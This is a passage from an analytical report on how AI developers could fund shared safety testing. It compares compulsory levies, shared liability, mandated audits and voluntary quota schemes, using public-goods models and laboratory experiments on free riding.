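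Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for AI evaluation, modelled partly on the audit regulator's fee and partly on the fees that drug companies pay. Companies would pay in advance on a sliding scale. An independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither the evaluators nor the companies would have a say in running the fund. Part of the money would go to reusable testing methods, available to everyone on equal terms. This part is closest to the joint programme in the worked example.

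### Making developers liable for each other

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier AI firm causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the others should cover the rest. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, which pay claims when an insurer fails. A firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

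Firms might take more risks if others had to pay for the consequences. Friedman's main safeguard is that the others pay only once the responsible firm has run out of money. He also considers a lower threshold, such as a fixed sum, because bankrupting a firm on the verge of a safety breakthrough might do more harm than good. Whatever the threshold, firms would have a reason to watch each other, and Friedman expects them to agree on shared safety tools and outside audits.

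Shared liability would make joint testing more valuable to each developer, but it would not remove the free-rider problem, because a safer industry lowers every firm's potential liability, including that of firms that paid nothing for the tests. In the worked example, the programme's value to each developer would have to rise from 20 to about 37 before all the willing developers joined under a quota of 7.

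A formula that bases each developer's share of the bill on its computing power or revenue would not reward it for paying for tests, because paying reduces neither. Friedman's suggestion that firms insure each other is more promising in this respect, because they could offer better cover to members that meet safety standards.

Friedman acknowledges that the proposal depends on courts finding firms liable. A statute would bind every firm, but he does not say what would happen to one that refused to pay. Firms could be strongly tempted to refuse, since the sums might be far larger than any ordinary levy. For comparison, he cites an estimate that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage.

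### Buying an audit or paying into a pool

Illinois uses a different form of compulsion. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028 to check their compliance. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, this applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, as WTOP News reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

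Illinois' bill requires each developer it covers to buy its own audit, so none can leave the cost to the others. The state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. That is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company just above the bill's $500 million threshold, and the penalty may not deter a developer whose audit would cost more, unless the state counts several violations. However, developers must publish summaries of their audits, so a missing audit is easy to notice, though a lenient one is much harder to detect.

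A pooled levy has two advantages over separate audits. It can pay once for things that every developer uses, whereas ten developers that each buy an audit may pay ten times for similar test tools. It also lets someone other than the developer choose the auditor. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the companies, but the developer still hires them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

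*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that even a small levy could sometimes pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing, but cautions that there is little evidence on how well the alternatives to company-paid audits work. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on who may audit and who must be audited. Kalkar and colleagues summarise eight enacted or proposed US measures and describe none as creating a pooled levy.

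### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

A milder approach lets developers choose whether to promise to take safety precautions, and punishes only those that break the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them, which lets it move faster but risks losing everything in a disaster.

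If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the model has three zones. When the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent, the developers are collectively better off taking the risk. Above about 78 percent, they tend to choose safety without any pressure. Between those two levels, both developers would gain from safety but tend to abandon it over time, because developers in the model copy whatever has been most successful.

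Before the race, the two developers can promise to take precautions, and the promise binds them only if both make it. If one breaks it, either an outside institution or the other developer slows it down as punishment, though the other developer also sets itself back by doing so. A developer that never promised goes unpunished. Han and colleagues find that this arrangement leads to more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone, under most of the conditions they test. It also doesn't discourage fast development in the low-risk zone, whereas penalizing every unsafe choice does. But if punishing sets the punisher back a lot and has little effect, some developers make the promise and then cheat.

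A developer that is willing to commit skips precautions when its partner refuses, so non-signers do not simply exploit safe developers. This response affects nobody else when there are only two developers, but in a programme with ten, stopping the tests because two refused to pay would also punish the other eight. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more players, but leave group commitments for future work. They also define a good outcome narrowly, since a disaster in their model takes away the developers' winnings but does not harm the public.

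*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models a third party that organises a commitment in advance and can reward players that keep to it as well as punish those that break it. Each of the two players pays a fixed cost to join, and there is no agreement if either refuses. A third party of this kind could hold the members of a quota scheme to their promise, but it has no power over a developer that never joins.

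### Capture, small firms and foreign developers

The first objection to compulsion is that the companies may come to control the system meant to check them. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. A levy would make evaluators less dependent on any one client, but they would still share the industry's social circles and many of its assumptions.

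OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which critics could take as a sign that the law suits them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) suggests a more charitable explanation. It models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it, and finds cases in which a minimum safety standard leaves both companies better off and the product safer. Each may therefore want a rule that binds the other. But in the same model, a low standard that applies only to the second company can lead the first to spend less on safety, making the finished product less safe than it would be with no standard.

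Compulsion can also be unfair to small firms. A flat charge of 6 would leave a developer worse off if the programme were worth only 5 to it. Illinois avoids this with its revenue threshold, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the law will cover only a handful of companies at first. But exemptions raise the bill for everyone else. If three of the ten developers were exempt, the other seven would pay 8.6 each. A sliding scale of charges is a compromise, and Kalkar and colleagues note that clothing brands already use one to fund factory safety under the International Accord.

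Domestic courts cannot easily fine developers outside the country's jurisdiction. A government with power over only four of the ten could still fund the programme by charging each of them 15, leaving each with a net gain of 5. But their foreign rivals would each gain 20, and any of the four could save 15 by moving abroad if the others kept paying.

A government can reduce this problem by charging every company that sells in its market, wherever it is based. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, according to WTOP News. Few large developers would want to give that up. Losing access is a weaker threat to a foreign developer that lets anyone download its models for free, since it may have few sales to lose.

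A compulsory levy can also fund a programme that costs more than it is worth. If testing were worth only 5 a year to each of the ten developers, its total benefit of 50 would be less than its cost of 60. No voluntary group would pay for it, but a levy could keep it running at a loss of 10 a year. But developers may ignore benefits to the public when they decide what testing is worth. If the same programme also spared people outside the industry harm worth 50 a year, it would be worth running even though the developers would never fund it themselves.

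## What happens as more developers join

Adding developers to the ten in the worked example brings in more possible payers, but it also makes each developer's payment less likely to decide whether the programme runs. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how much each new developer adds to the programme's cost. If the programme costs 60 however many developers use it, 100 developers can fund it more reliably than ten. If each developer adds 6 to the cost, so that the programme costs 600 for 100 developers, a voluntary scheme nearly always fails.

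### Two rates of decline

Among ten developers, eight are willing on average, and the actual number is usually within one or two of that. Among 100, the average is 80 and the actual number is usually between 76 and 84. The average grows tenfold, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically differs from its average, grows only from 1.3 to 4. This is because chance differences between developers largely cancel out in a bigger group. For n developers, the standard deviation is 0.4√n.

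A willing developer is decisive only if the number of others that join is exactly one below the quota. In a group of n developers, the range of likely numbers widens with √n, so the probability of any particular number shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Sugaya and Wolitzky use the probability of the most likely number, Δ, to cap what a willing developer will pay. This cap is 20Δ, so it falls by a factor of about three when the group grows tenfold, while a developer's share of a fixed cost falls by a factor of ten.

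| Developers | Detectability Δ | Cap on a willing developer's average payment | Average payment needed every year, cost fixed at 60 | Average payment needed every year, cost of 6 per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.302 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.63 | 0.075 | 7.5 |

Ten developers can pay only four-fifths of what they need. If the cost stayed fixed, 100 developers could pay well over twice what they need, but if it were 6 per developer, they could pay only about a quarter of it.

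On average, the group can raise at most the cap multiplied by the average number of willing developers, which is about 16√n a year. For 100 developers, this is about 160 a year, so a programme that costs 600 could run at most 26 percent of the time. The limit applies to any voluntary scheme that meets the theorem's assumptions, including schemes much more complex than a quota.

### The quota for 100 developers

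As before, a willing developer joins the quota scheme if its average payment is at most 20 times its chance of being decisive. The table shows the quotas on either side of the point where joining becomes worthwhile.

| Cost | Quota | 20 × chance of being decisive | Average payment of a joiner | Does joining pay? | Chance that enough developers are willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74 | 0.59 | 0.71 | No | 94% |
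| 60 | 75 | 0.82 | 0.68 | Yes | 91% |
| 600 | 84 | 1.34 | 1.44 | No | 19% |
| 600 | 85 | 1.02 | 0.96 | Yes | 13% |

With the cost fixed at 60, the lowest workable quota is 75 and the programme runs about 91 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for ten developers. With a cost of 600, the lowest workable quota is 85 and the programme runs about 13 percent of the time.

In both cases, the programme would run slightly more often if the quota were one lower, even though a few willing developers would then hide. If all willing developers behave alike, about one in 100 of them hides, and the programme runs 93 percent of the time with a quota of 74 and 14 percent with a quota of 84. With ten developers, by contrast, lowering the quota made the programme run less often.

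The quota has to rise with the group. If 100 developers kept the old quota of 8 for a programme costing 60, each willing developer would usually leave the job to others, joining with a probability of only about 0.08, and the programme would run about a third of the time. Nöldeke and Peña study the harsher case in which contributors pay a fixed amount and get no refund. They find that if the threshold stays fixed above one, a bigger group is less likely to get the public good and its members are worse off on average, even in the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike.

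### Why a fixed cost makes failure rare

The cap on payments also explains why the two quotas fall on opposite sides of 80, the average number of willing developers. Suppose the programme runs when exactly m developers are willing. Each of those m will pay up to 20 for that outcome, because hiding would put it at risk. But the programme can then also run if m + 1 developers are willing and one of them hides, which lowers what those m + 1 will pay. Weighted by how likely the two cases are, the net effect on the money the group can raise is

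20 × [m − 4(n − m)] = 100 × (m − 0.8n).

The 4 is the probability that a developer is willing divided by the probability that it is a free rider. The programme therefore raises money when it runs with an above-average number of willing developers and loses money when it runs with a below-average number. It can cover a cost of C only if the average number of willing developers when it runs exceeds the overall average by at least C/100.

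For a cost of 60, the required excess is 0.6 of a developer, which a group of 100 can reach by cancelling the programme in the worst 9 percent of cases. This raises the average from 80 to 80.7. For a cost of 600, the excess is six developers, and the group has to cancel the programme in nearly all cases. Even if an organiser chose the best possible occasions to run the programme, with lotteries in borderline cases, it could run no more than 93 percent of the time at a cost of 60 and 15 percent at a cost of 600. The simple quota comes close to both limits.

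The next table repeats the calculation for other group sizes, using the lowest quota at which every willing developer joins.

| Developers | Quota, cost fixed at 60 | Programme runs | Quota, cost of 6 per developer | Programme runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 68% | 8 | 68% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% | 17 | 41% |
| 50 | 37 | 89% | 42 | 31% |
| 100 | 75 | 91% | 85 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 774 | 98% | 859 | less than one time in a million |

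The row for 20 developers matters most in practice because few companies build the most advanced models. Even going from ten developers to 20 raises the programme's chances to 80 percent in one case and lowers them to 41 percent in the other.

If the cost is fixed, the quota can be set further below the average number of willing developers as the group grows. The gap is 5 developers (about 1.3 standard deviations) in a group of 100 and 26 (about 2.1) in a group of 1,000, so a shortfall large enough to stop the programme becomes rare. If the cost grows with the group, the quota has to exceed the average by about 6 percent of the group's size. For 1,000 developers that is nearly 60, while the number of willing developers typically differs from its average by only 13.

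Hellwig (2003) proves a general result of the same kind in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, which studies a good that nobody can be kept from using and whose benefits and costs do not depend on how many people take part. A scheme for providing the good must make each person willing to participate and to reveal honestly how much the good is worth to them. If the efficient amount of the good stays below some limit as the group grows, the amount that the best such scheme provides approaches the efficient amount. An earlier version, *The Impact of the Number of Participants* (2001), also concludes that more participants are always beneficial under these cost conditions.

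The limit on the efficient amount matters because a larger group may want a larger programme. One hundred developers that each gain from every extra test should buy more tests than ten. Hellwig also considers the case in which the efficient amount grows without limit. He assumes that a 1 percent increase in the good always changes its benefit by a fixed percentage, and its cost by a fixed percentage. The amount provided then becomes large in absolute terms but small compared with the efficient amount. Similarly, under the ceiling of 16√n, a thousand developers can raise about 500, which is ten times as much as ten developers can raise but a much smaller fraction of what the group stands to gain.

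If the cost per developer stays constant, Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies and the probability of provision approaches zero as more developers join. Kambhampati shows how fast this can happen with a cautious, profit-maximising provider. If 80 of 100 developers value the programme at 20, the rest value it at nothing and the cost is 6 per developer, the chance of provision is below one in a thousand by his bound. The quota does better, partly because it doesn't need to make a profit and is set using a known probability that a developer is willing to pay.

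Even with a fixed cost, some voluntary schemes fail as more developers join. In the model of Konishi and Shinohara (2010), people choose whether to participate, participants pay according to an agreed rule, and outsiders benefit for free. As the economy grows through replication, the amount of the public good falls to zero under any rule that meets a continuity condition. A quota is designed to break this condition, because the whole programme stops if one member is missing. If the programme instead shrinks only a little for each developer that stays out, developers in a large group have almost no reason to join.

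### Which testing costs grow

Methods and test suites are mostly fixed costs. Working out how to detect a dangerous ability, writing the tasks and checking the scoring cost about the same whether ten developers use the result or 100. Tests do need replacing, because models eventually master old ones and leaked questions end up in training data. But the cost of replacing them depends more on the pace of AI progress than on the number of members. Wider use might raise this cost a little by causing faster leaks.

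A secure facility has a fixed cost up to its capacity. The isolation, guards and access rules have to be in place before the first model arrives, and a second model adds little to the cost. Once the facility is full, the members need another room or building, so the cost rises in steps.

Testing takes more of evaluators' time and more computing power as the number of models grows. An evaluator who studies a model closely, interviews its developer's staff and writes a report has to start again with the next model. The number of models matters more than the number of companies, because one developer that releases ten models a year may need more testing than five that release one each.

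Most programmes would have both a fixed cost and costs that grow with the group. Suppose a programme costs 60 plus 1 for each developer. With ten developers, the total is 70, the lowest workable quota is 8, and the programme runs 68 percent of the time. With 100 developers, the total is 160, the quota is 78, and it runs 74 percent of the time. With 1,000, the total is 1,060, the quota is 802, and it runs only 46 percent of the time. Adding developers helps while the fixed cost is a large share of the total, but hurts once the per-developer costs far exceed the fixed cost.

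This suggests pooling only the fixed costs. The members could jointly pay for methods, test suites and the facility's basic security, while each developer paid for the evaluators who examine its own models. The operator can refuse to test the models of a developer that doesn't pay, so funding the evaluators does not depend on anybody being decisive. Hellwig's result for goods from which non-payers can be excluded also supports this. As the group grows, the amount of such a good provided does not shrink towards zero relative to the efficient amount.

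Separate payment may lead developers to buy too little testing, though, even if the shared tools are excellent. A developer deciding how thoroughly to test its own model has little reason to count the benefit to others of a safer industry or a published finding.

### Other arrangements that help and then hurt

Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, find the same pattern with a different cause. In their model, group members decide every period whether to contribute to a public good, but each member is sometimes unable to. One contribution is enough to provide the good. Members see only whether somebody contributed, and they stop cooperating for a while after a period in which nobody did.

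The model fits informal sharing of safety findings better than it fits a joint budget. Suppose each developer has a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a fault that also affects the others' models. Publishing the discovery costs the finder 6 and brings it no benefit, but it is worth 20 to each developer that made no discovery of its own. Developers publish because they expect to need others' findings in later years. Suppose also that they stop sharing for good after the first year in which nobody publishes a finding.

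With two developers, sharing is never worthwhile, because neither can count on the other having anything to share. With three, it is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.91, and with five, if it is at least 0.84. The required discount factor then rises to 0.95 with ten developers and above 0.998 with 20.

Wang and Zudenkova attribute the turn to two opposing effects. A larger group makes future cooperation more valuable, since somebody will nearly always have a finding to share. It also makes staying silent safer, since somebody else will probably publish that year. They prove that, for a middle range of contribution costs, the first effect dominates in small groups and the second in large ones. At low costs, a larger group only makes cooperation harder.

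The decline is much steeper here than under a quota. Each additional developer lowers by 30 percent the chance that a silent finder is the only finder, because the group needs only one publication however large it becomes. The contributors also do not split the cost, so a larger group does not offset the decline by reducing each contributor's share. The members' inability to contribute is temporary, whereas a free rider in the testing example never pays.

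Testing in pairs also becomes harder to sustain in a large group. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a strategy in which each player permanently stops cooperating with any partner that cheats it but continues to cooperate with the others. In the earlier example of random pairs, where a test costs the tester 2 and is worth 6 to the partner, a developer that skips a test saves 2 now and loses 4 whenever it meets that partner again. With ten developers, the same pair meets every nine years on average, and the threat of losing that partner's cooperation deters skipping if the discount factor is at least 0.82. With 100 developers, the same pair meets every 99 years, and the discount factor has to be at least 0.98.

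### Developers with less to gain

The fixed-cost result assumes that each newcomer values the programme as much as the first ten developers did. Suppose instead that the programme is worth 200 to the industry in total, split equally among 100 developers. Each then gains 2 from a programme that costs 60. The decision to join depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, and 60 to 2 is the same as 600 to 20. The lowest workable quota is therefore 85 again, and the programme runs 13 percent of the time, even though its cost has not changed.

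In practice, newcomers are likely to be smaller than the companies already in the group. With a quota of 75 and a cost of 60, a developer joins only if the programme is worth at least 16.6 to it, assuming all the other willing developers join. If ten large developers gain 20 each and 90 small ones gain 2 each, the small ones will hide, and a quota of 75 will fail. The organiser would do better to set a quota of 8 for the large developers alone. That returns the programme to its original 68 percent but adds 90 free riders.

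Differences in size can also protect a scheme as more developers join. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that their approach could extend to games with several populations, such as buyers and sellers, whose members are interchangeable only within each population. Large and small developers could be two such populations. If the group asks only large companies to fund the programme, a large company's chance of being decisive depends on how many other large companies there are, and does not shrink when dozens of small developers start to benefit.

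### Shocks that affect everyone

So far, each developer's willingness has been independent of the others'. But a fall in investment could make many of them unwilling at once, and a frightening accident could make many of them willing. Suppose each developer is willing with probability 0.9 in a good period and 0.7 in a bad one. Good and bad periods are equally likely, so the average is still 0.8, and nobody knows which kind of period it is when deciding whether to join.

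With 100 developers, a quota of 75 and a cost of 60, the programme almost always runs in good periods but only 16 percent of the time in bad ones, or 58 percent overall. Lowering the quota to 68 raises the overall figure to 86 percent, and willing developers still join. Because errors no longer cancel out across the group, the organiser has to set the quota low enough to be met in bad periods. At a cost of 600, the lowest workable quota is 92. The programme then runs about a third of the time in good periods and practically never in bad ones, or 16 percent overall, which is hardly better than before.

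*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) examines this kind of common shock when the cost may rise with the number of participants. If people's valuations of the good are independent, the average in a large group is almost certain in advance, so a government could decide once and rarely be wrong. With a common shock, the government has to learn from the participants each time whether the good is worth providing.

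When participation is compulsory, members of a large group gain little by lying about how much they value the good, because everyone pays the same share and hardly anyone's report affects the decision. If they can refuse to take part after learning how much they value it, however, an efficient scheme no longer covers its costs, and an outsider has to make up the difference.

### A wrong estimate of willingness

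The quota of 75 depends on an estimate that 80 percent of developers are willing. The next table shows how often a programme costing 60 would run with 100 developers if the organiser chose the quota without knowing the true figure. It assumes that the developers know the true figure, and that some willing ones hide when the quota is low enough to make hiding attractive.

| Quota | 70% willing | 80% willing | 90% willing |
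|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 75 | 16% | 91% | 93% |
| 86 | below 0.1% | 8% | 93% |

A quota that is too low loses the group at most a few percentage points, because enough willing developers still join, but one that is too high can be disastrous. With ten developers, setting the quota too low led to a larger loss. An organiser with a large group and a fixed cost should therefore choose a lower quota if it is unsure.

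A low quota offers less protection if the developers share the organiser's mistake. Suppose everyone believes that 80 percent of developers are willing when only 70 percent are. With a quota of 75, every willing developer joins and the programme runs 16 percent of the time. With a quota of 65, about 12 percent of the willing developers hide because they expect plenty of others to join, and the programme runs only 28 percent of the time.

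More elaborate schemes still need a good estimate. Hellwig considers it highly implausible that a scheme's designer would know what the participants believe about each other. Without that knowledge, and with more than two participants, no scheme that treats them alike can guarantee, whatever the distribution of values, that it will provide the good efficiently, collect exactly what the good costs and keep honesty worthwhile. The gap between the money collected and the cost becomes small in a large group, but only in a setting where nobody can decline to take part.

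## What experiments show about thresholds and hidden contributions

The four views rest on assumptions about how people behave when they share a cost. Economists have tested many of these assumptions by having volunteers play for real money, usually in threshold or linear games. In a linear game, each contribution slightly raises everyone's earnings but returns less to the giver than it cost, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Large studies of how many people free ride have used linear games, although a testing programme with a minimum cost is closer to a threshold game.

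### How often groups reach a threshold

Marks and Croson had 12 groups of five people play a threshold game for 25 rounds. In each round, every player received 55 tokens worth a cent each and chose how many to put into a group account. If the account reached 125 tokens, each player earned 50 cents. If it fell short, the players got their tokens back. After each round, the experimenters announced only the total.

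Under these rules, a group can get stuck below the threshold, like ten developers that pledge 4 each. A group is stuck only if no member could gain by making up the whole shortfall alone, which in this game requires a total below 94 tokens. This happened in only two of the 300 rounds, which supports Bagnoli and Lipman's argument that such failures are fragile. Groups may also have fallen short in some of the other 298 rounds without being stuck. For example, a group that raised 120 tokens would go without the good, but at least one member would have gained by adding the last five.

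In theory, a successful group raises exactly the threshold. Bagnoli and McKee (1991) observed this 54 percent of the time, but Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) observed it only 3 percent of the time in their most comparable sessions. The two experiments differed in several ways, including group size and instructions, but Marks and Croson attribute the gap mainly to the rebate rule, which determines what happens to contributions above the threshold. Bagnoli and McKee discarded any surplus, while Isaac and colleagues used it to provide more of a public good. When Marks and Croson varied only the rebate rule, groups more often raised exactly the threshold if the surplus was discarded than if it was returned to the players or used to provide more of a similar good.

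This contradicts the prediction that, because all three rebate rules have the same equilibria, the choice between them should make no difference. Overshooting can, however, benefit the group. When the surplus bought more of a similar good, an extra token cost its giver 1 cent but earned the five players 2 cents in total. Developers that plan to spend leftover money on extra tests can therefore expect less predictable totals, but not necessarily more failures.

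Refunds seem to help in experiments, although they create more equilibria in which the programme fails. Hamaguchi (2004) reports in *Does Observation of Others Affect People's Cooperative Behavior?* that Cadsby and Maynes (1999) found that a money-back guarantee encouraged people to contribute. They also found that people gave more when they could choose any amount than when they had to give everything or nothing. This is slight evidence against a quota, under which each developer can only pay a full share or stay out.

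Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested a stronger incentive in laboratory crowdfunding, paying a bonus to people who had contributed to a failed campaign. They found that these bonuses can raise the success rate by 50 percent or more. Offering the bonus only to early contributors worked as well as offering it to everyone, and cost less. This supports Tabarrok's claim that such a bonus can overcome pessimism if somebody guarantees the money.

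How much people contribute also depends on what the good is worth relative to what they give up for it. *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 2000) develops a measure of this for threshold games, reviews its effect in earlier experiments and reports experiments that varied it. In Marks and Croson's earlier game, the good was worth 250 tokens to the group and cost 125, a ratio of 2. The testing programme's ratio is 200 to 60, or about 3.3, so it should be easier to fund, other things being equal.

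List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested the theory of threshold goods in a charity's capital campaign. They point out that a field experiment tests both the mathematics of the model and its assumptions about behaviour. They also cite fundraising experts who recommend starting with seed money of 20 to 40 percent of the target, which would be 12 to 24 for the testing programme. The upper figure is close to the 28 that an outside funder would have to cover to make a quota of 7 work, although fundraisers use seed money to build confidence as well as to reduce the amount left to raise.

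Marks and Croson's players knew the threshold, but developers planning a test facility may be unsure what it will cost. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) examines how groups behave when they are unsure of the threshold. The version they published in 2015 distinguishes probabilistic thresholds, where players know the odds, from ambiguous ones, where they do not. Nitzan and Romano's theory predicts that groups often contribute too little when the cost is uncertain. Results from games with a known threshold are therefore probably too optimistic for a facility whose cost is uncertain.

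### Seeing the total or seeing who paid

Croson and Marks (1998) tested three levels of information in *Identifiability of Individual Contributions in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*. Some groups saw only the total. Others saw a list of individual contributions in random order, without names, and the rest saw who had given what.

Groups that saw only the total contributed and groups that saw each contribution with a name were the most successful. Groups that saw the individual contributions without names contributed least and coordinated worst. Standard theory does not predict this, because players can add up the list and ignore the individual amounts. One possible explanation is that generous players could see that somebody had given less than they did, but could not respond to that person without knowing who it was.

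The result supports the view that a threshold can work without a record of who paid. It also suggests that a testing programme's accountant should publish either the total alone or a full list with names. But the experiment does not refute the sceptics' argument, which applies even when every payment is public.

Hamaguchi tested whether it helps when people choose to let others see their contributions. Groups of five students in Kyoto played threshold games without refunds. In one version they saw only the total, and in another they saw each contribution but not who made it. In a third, each player announced before contributing whether the others could see the amount. The announcement cost nothing and did not commit anyone to give, so in theory it should have had no effect.

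The option to disclose raised contributions significantly when a surplus bought more of the good, but had no clear effect when the surplus was worthless. A plausible reason is that disclosing a large contribution encourages others to match it, which helps only if the group can use the extra money. If so, voluntary disclosure would do more for a shared test suite, where more money always buys more tests, than for a facility with a fixed price.

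### When only some members need to pay

Riyanto and Roy tested whether people learn to take turns. They had 231 students in Singapore play a threshold game in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, players could spend a token on the group or keep it. If enough players spent their tokens (one in some sessions, two in others), everyone earned 100 points, and those who had kept their tokens also earned the tokens' value. Tokens were not refunded, so when the threshold was two, a player who was the only one to spend a token earned nothing. The players could not talk, but they had a minute to decide and could see when others spent their tokens.

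When every token was worth 50 points, groups took turns without any agreement. This supports the idea that equal members can share a burden by taking turns. When the tokens had different values and everyone could see them, groups seldom rotated. The players with the least valuable tokens learned to contribute, and groups provided the good as efficiently as those with equal tokens. When players knew only their own token's value, rotation was also rare and groups coordinated less well, especially if two players had to contribute.

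AI developers are closest to this last case, because no company knows exactly what joint testing is worth to its rivals. The experiment therefore suggests that rotation would work better for a few similar companies than for a mixed group.

Seeing others pay also helps groups coordinate. Riyanto and Roy cite experiments by Erev and Rapoport (1990) and Coats and colleagues (2009), which found that groups fund threshold goods more efficiently when members contribute one after another than when they all decide at once. A quota scheme could therefore let developers sign up publicly, one at a time. But this might also encourage them to wait, since players in Riyanto and Roy's experiment tended to delay their payments when they could see the value of each other's tokens.

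Before the main game, the students also said how much they would give in a linear game for each possible average contribution by the others. Riyanto and Roy used the answers to identify free riders. Among groups with equal tokens, those without a free rider took turns 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 46.2 percent for those with at least one. The comparison probably rests on only about 26 groups, a third of the total. Still, taking turns requires every member to contribute, so some students classed as free riders in the linear game must have contributed in the threshold game.

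### How many people behave as free riders

In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people who played linear games. They first sorted the players by what they gave in the first round. They classed those who gave at most 10 percent of the money available as free riders, those who gave at least 90 percent as full contributors, and everyone in between as conditional cooperators, meaning people who give if others do.

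They then looked at each person's behaviour over the whole game and identified another group, which they call Switchers. These players moved between cooperating and free riding, with close to an even chance of switching in each round. The last column of the table therefore overlaps with the others.

| Length of game | Free riders | Conditional cooperators | Full contributors | Switchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
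| 7 rounds | 14% | 75% | 12% | 41% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 45% | 39% | 34% |
| 20 rounds | 23% | 51% | 26% | 10% |
| 30 rounds | 9% | 49% | 43% | 0% |
| All games | 14.0% | 58.4% | 27.6% | 21.4% |

Hausladen and colleagues compare these figures with a meta-analysis by Thöni and Volk, who found 19.2 percent free riders and 61.3 percent conditional cooperators. The experiments in that analysis asked people what they would give at each level of others' contributions. Their answers are better evidence of conditional cooperation than a single first-round contribution, which cannot show whether someone responds to others.

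These shares of free riders are close to the 20 percent in the worked example. If 19.2 percent of developers were free riders, a quota of 8 would let the programme run about 70 percent of the time. If 14 percent were, it would run about 78 percent of the time, allowing for some willing developers hiding.

But the match arises partly because the same terms describe different things. In a linear game, a player always earns more by giving nothing, so even a developer that would pay whenever its contribution was decisive might give nothing. Linear games could therefore overstate the number of players who would never pay for a threshold good, as Riyanto and Roy's rotating groups suggest. They could also make people look more reliable than they are, because many conditional cooperators give out of fairness or to match others, rather than out of self-interest, as willing developers do.

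Behaviour also depends on the situation. Hausladen and colleagues list results from Fallucci (2021), who classed 9 percent of players as purely self-interested when groups stayed together and 52 percent when groups changed. The sceptics' model treats free riding as a fixed trait. If much of it is a response to playing with strangers, a stable group of developers may contain fewer free riders than a survey of one-off decisions would suggest.

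If a fifth of players are Switchers, who stop contributing for a while and then resume, a rule that ends cooperation after one missed payment will often punish a temporary lapse. Hausladen and colleagues therefore recommend patience, which fits the case for one-year suspensions over permanent ones. However, Switchers became rarer as games got longer, and none appeared in the 30-round games. The types are also not clearly separated. In the 10-round games, the six groups explained only 29.5 percent of the variation in how people played.

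### Whether early anonymity reveals how many are selfish

If groups do contain a mixture of types, members would benefit from knowing the mixture before they commit much money. *The Benefit of Anonymity in Public Goods Games* (Hugh-Jones and Reinstein, 2010) argues that a small anonymous round can reveal it. When contributions are public, selfish players have a reason to give generously at first so that the group doesn't exclude them. Anonymity removes that reason, so they can free ride at once, and the group learns how many selfish members it has, though not who they are.

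Hugh-Jones and Reinstein tested this on 120 people at the University of Jena in Germany. In each repetition, three members of a group of five played a small linear game. The other two saw the contributions and could each vote to exclude one of the three from a larger linear game that followed. The experimenters carried out one of the two votes, chosen at random. The voters could link each contribution to a player in only half of the groups. The main sessions had 15 repetitions, with new groups each time.

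When voters could see who gave what, a player who gave nothing in the small game had about a 78 percent chance of being excluded, compared with 4 percent for one who gave four units. Many players therefore gave generously in the small game and little in the large one. Their early contributions barely predicted their later behavior.

Average contributions to the large game stayed above 30 percent when the first stage was anonymous, but fell to around 10 percent when it was not. Players with an anonymous first stage also predicted each other's later contributions more accurately, and earned an average of €4.58 instead of €3.35. People in the same session kept meeting each other in new groups, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each participant's choices were independent. When Hugh-Jones and Reinstein treated the anonymous and revealed halves of each session as single observations,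 the difference in contributions was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

The experiment supports the idea that uncertainty about types discourages contributions. But it stopped selfish players in Jena from pretending to be cooperative to stay in the group, whereas the sceptics worry about willing developers who pretend to be free riders to avoid paying for the testing programme.

Suppose the ten developers first paid small anonymous sums into a trial fund and then set the quota equal to the number of payments. A developer willing to contribute could still withhold its payment and free ride, as it could when first-year payments decided who shared the cost, and anonymity would not discourage this. The trial would work only if developers resembled conditional cooperators, who want to contribute when they know that others will.

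Anonymity might be more useful for early donations. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2009), in *Secret Santa*, give the example of a charity that needs a minimum sum. A public gift may be an attempt to win publicity, but an anonymous one brings the donor no credit, so it is a better sign of real commitment. For joint testing, this benefit has to be weighed against the influence that knowing which company made a commitment may have on others.

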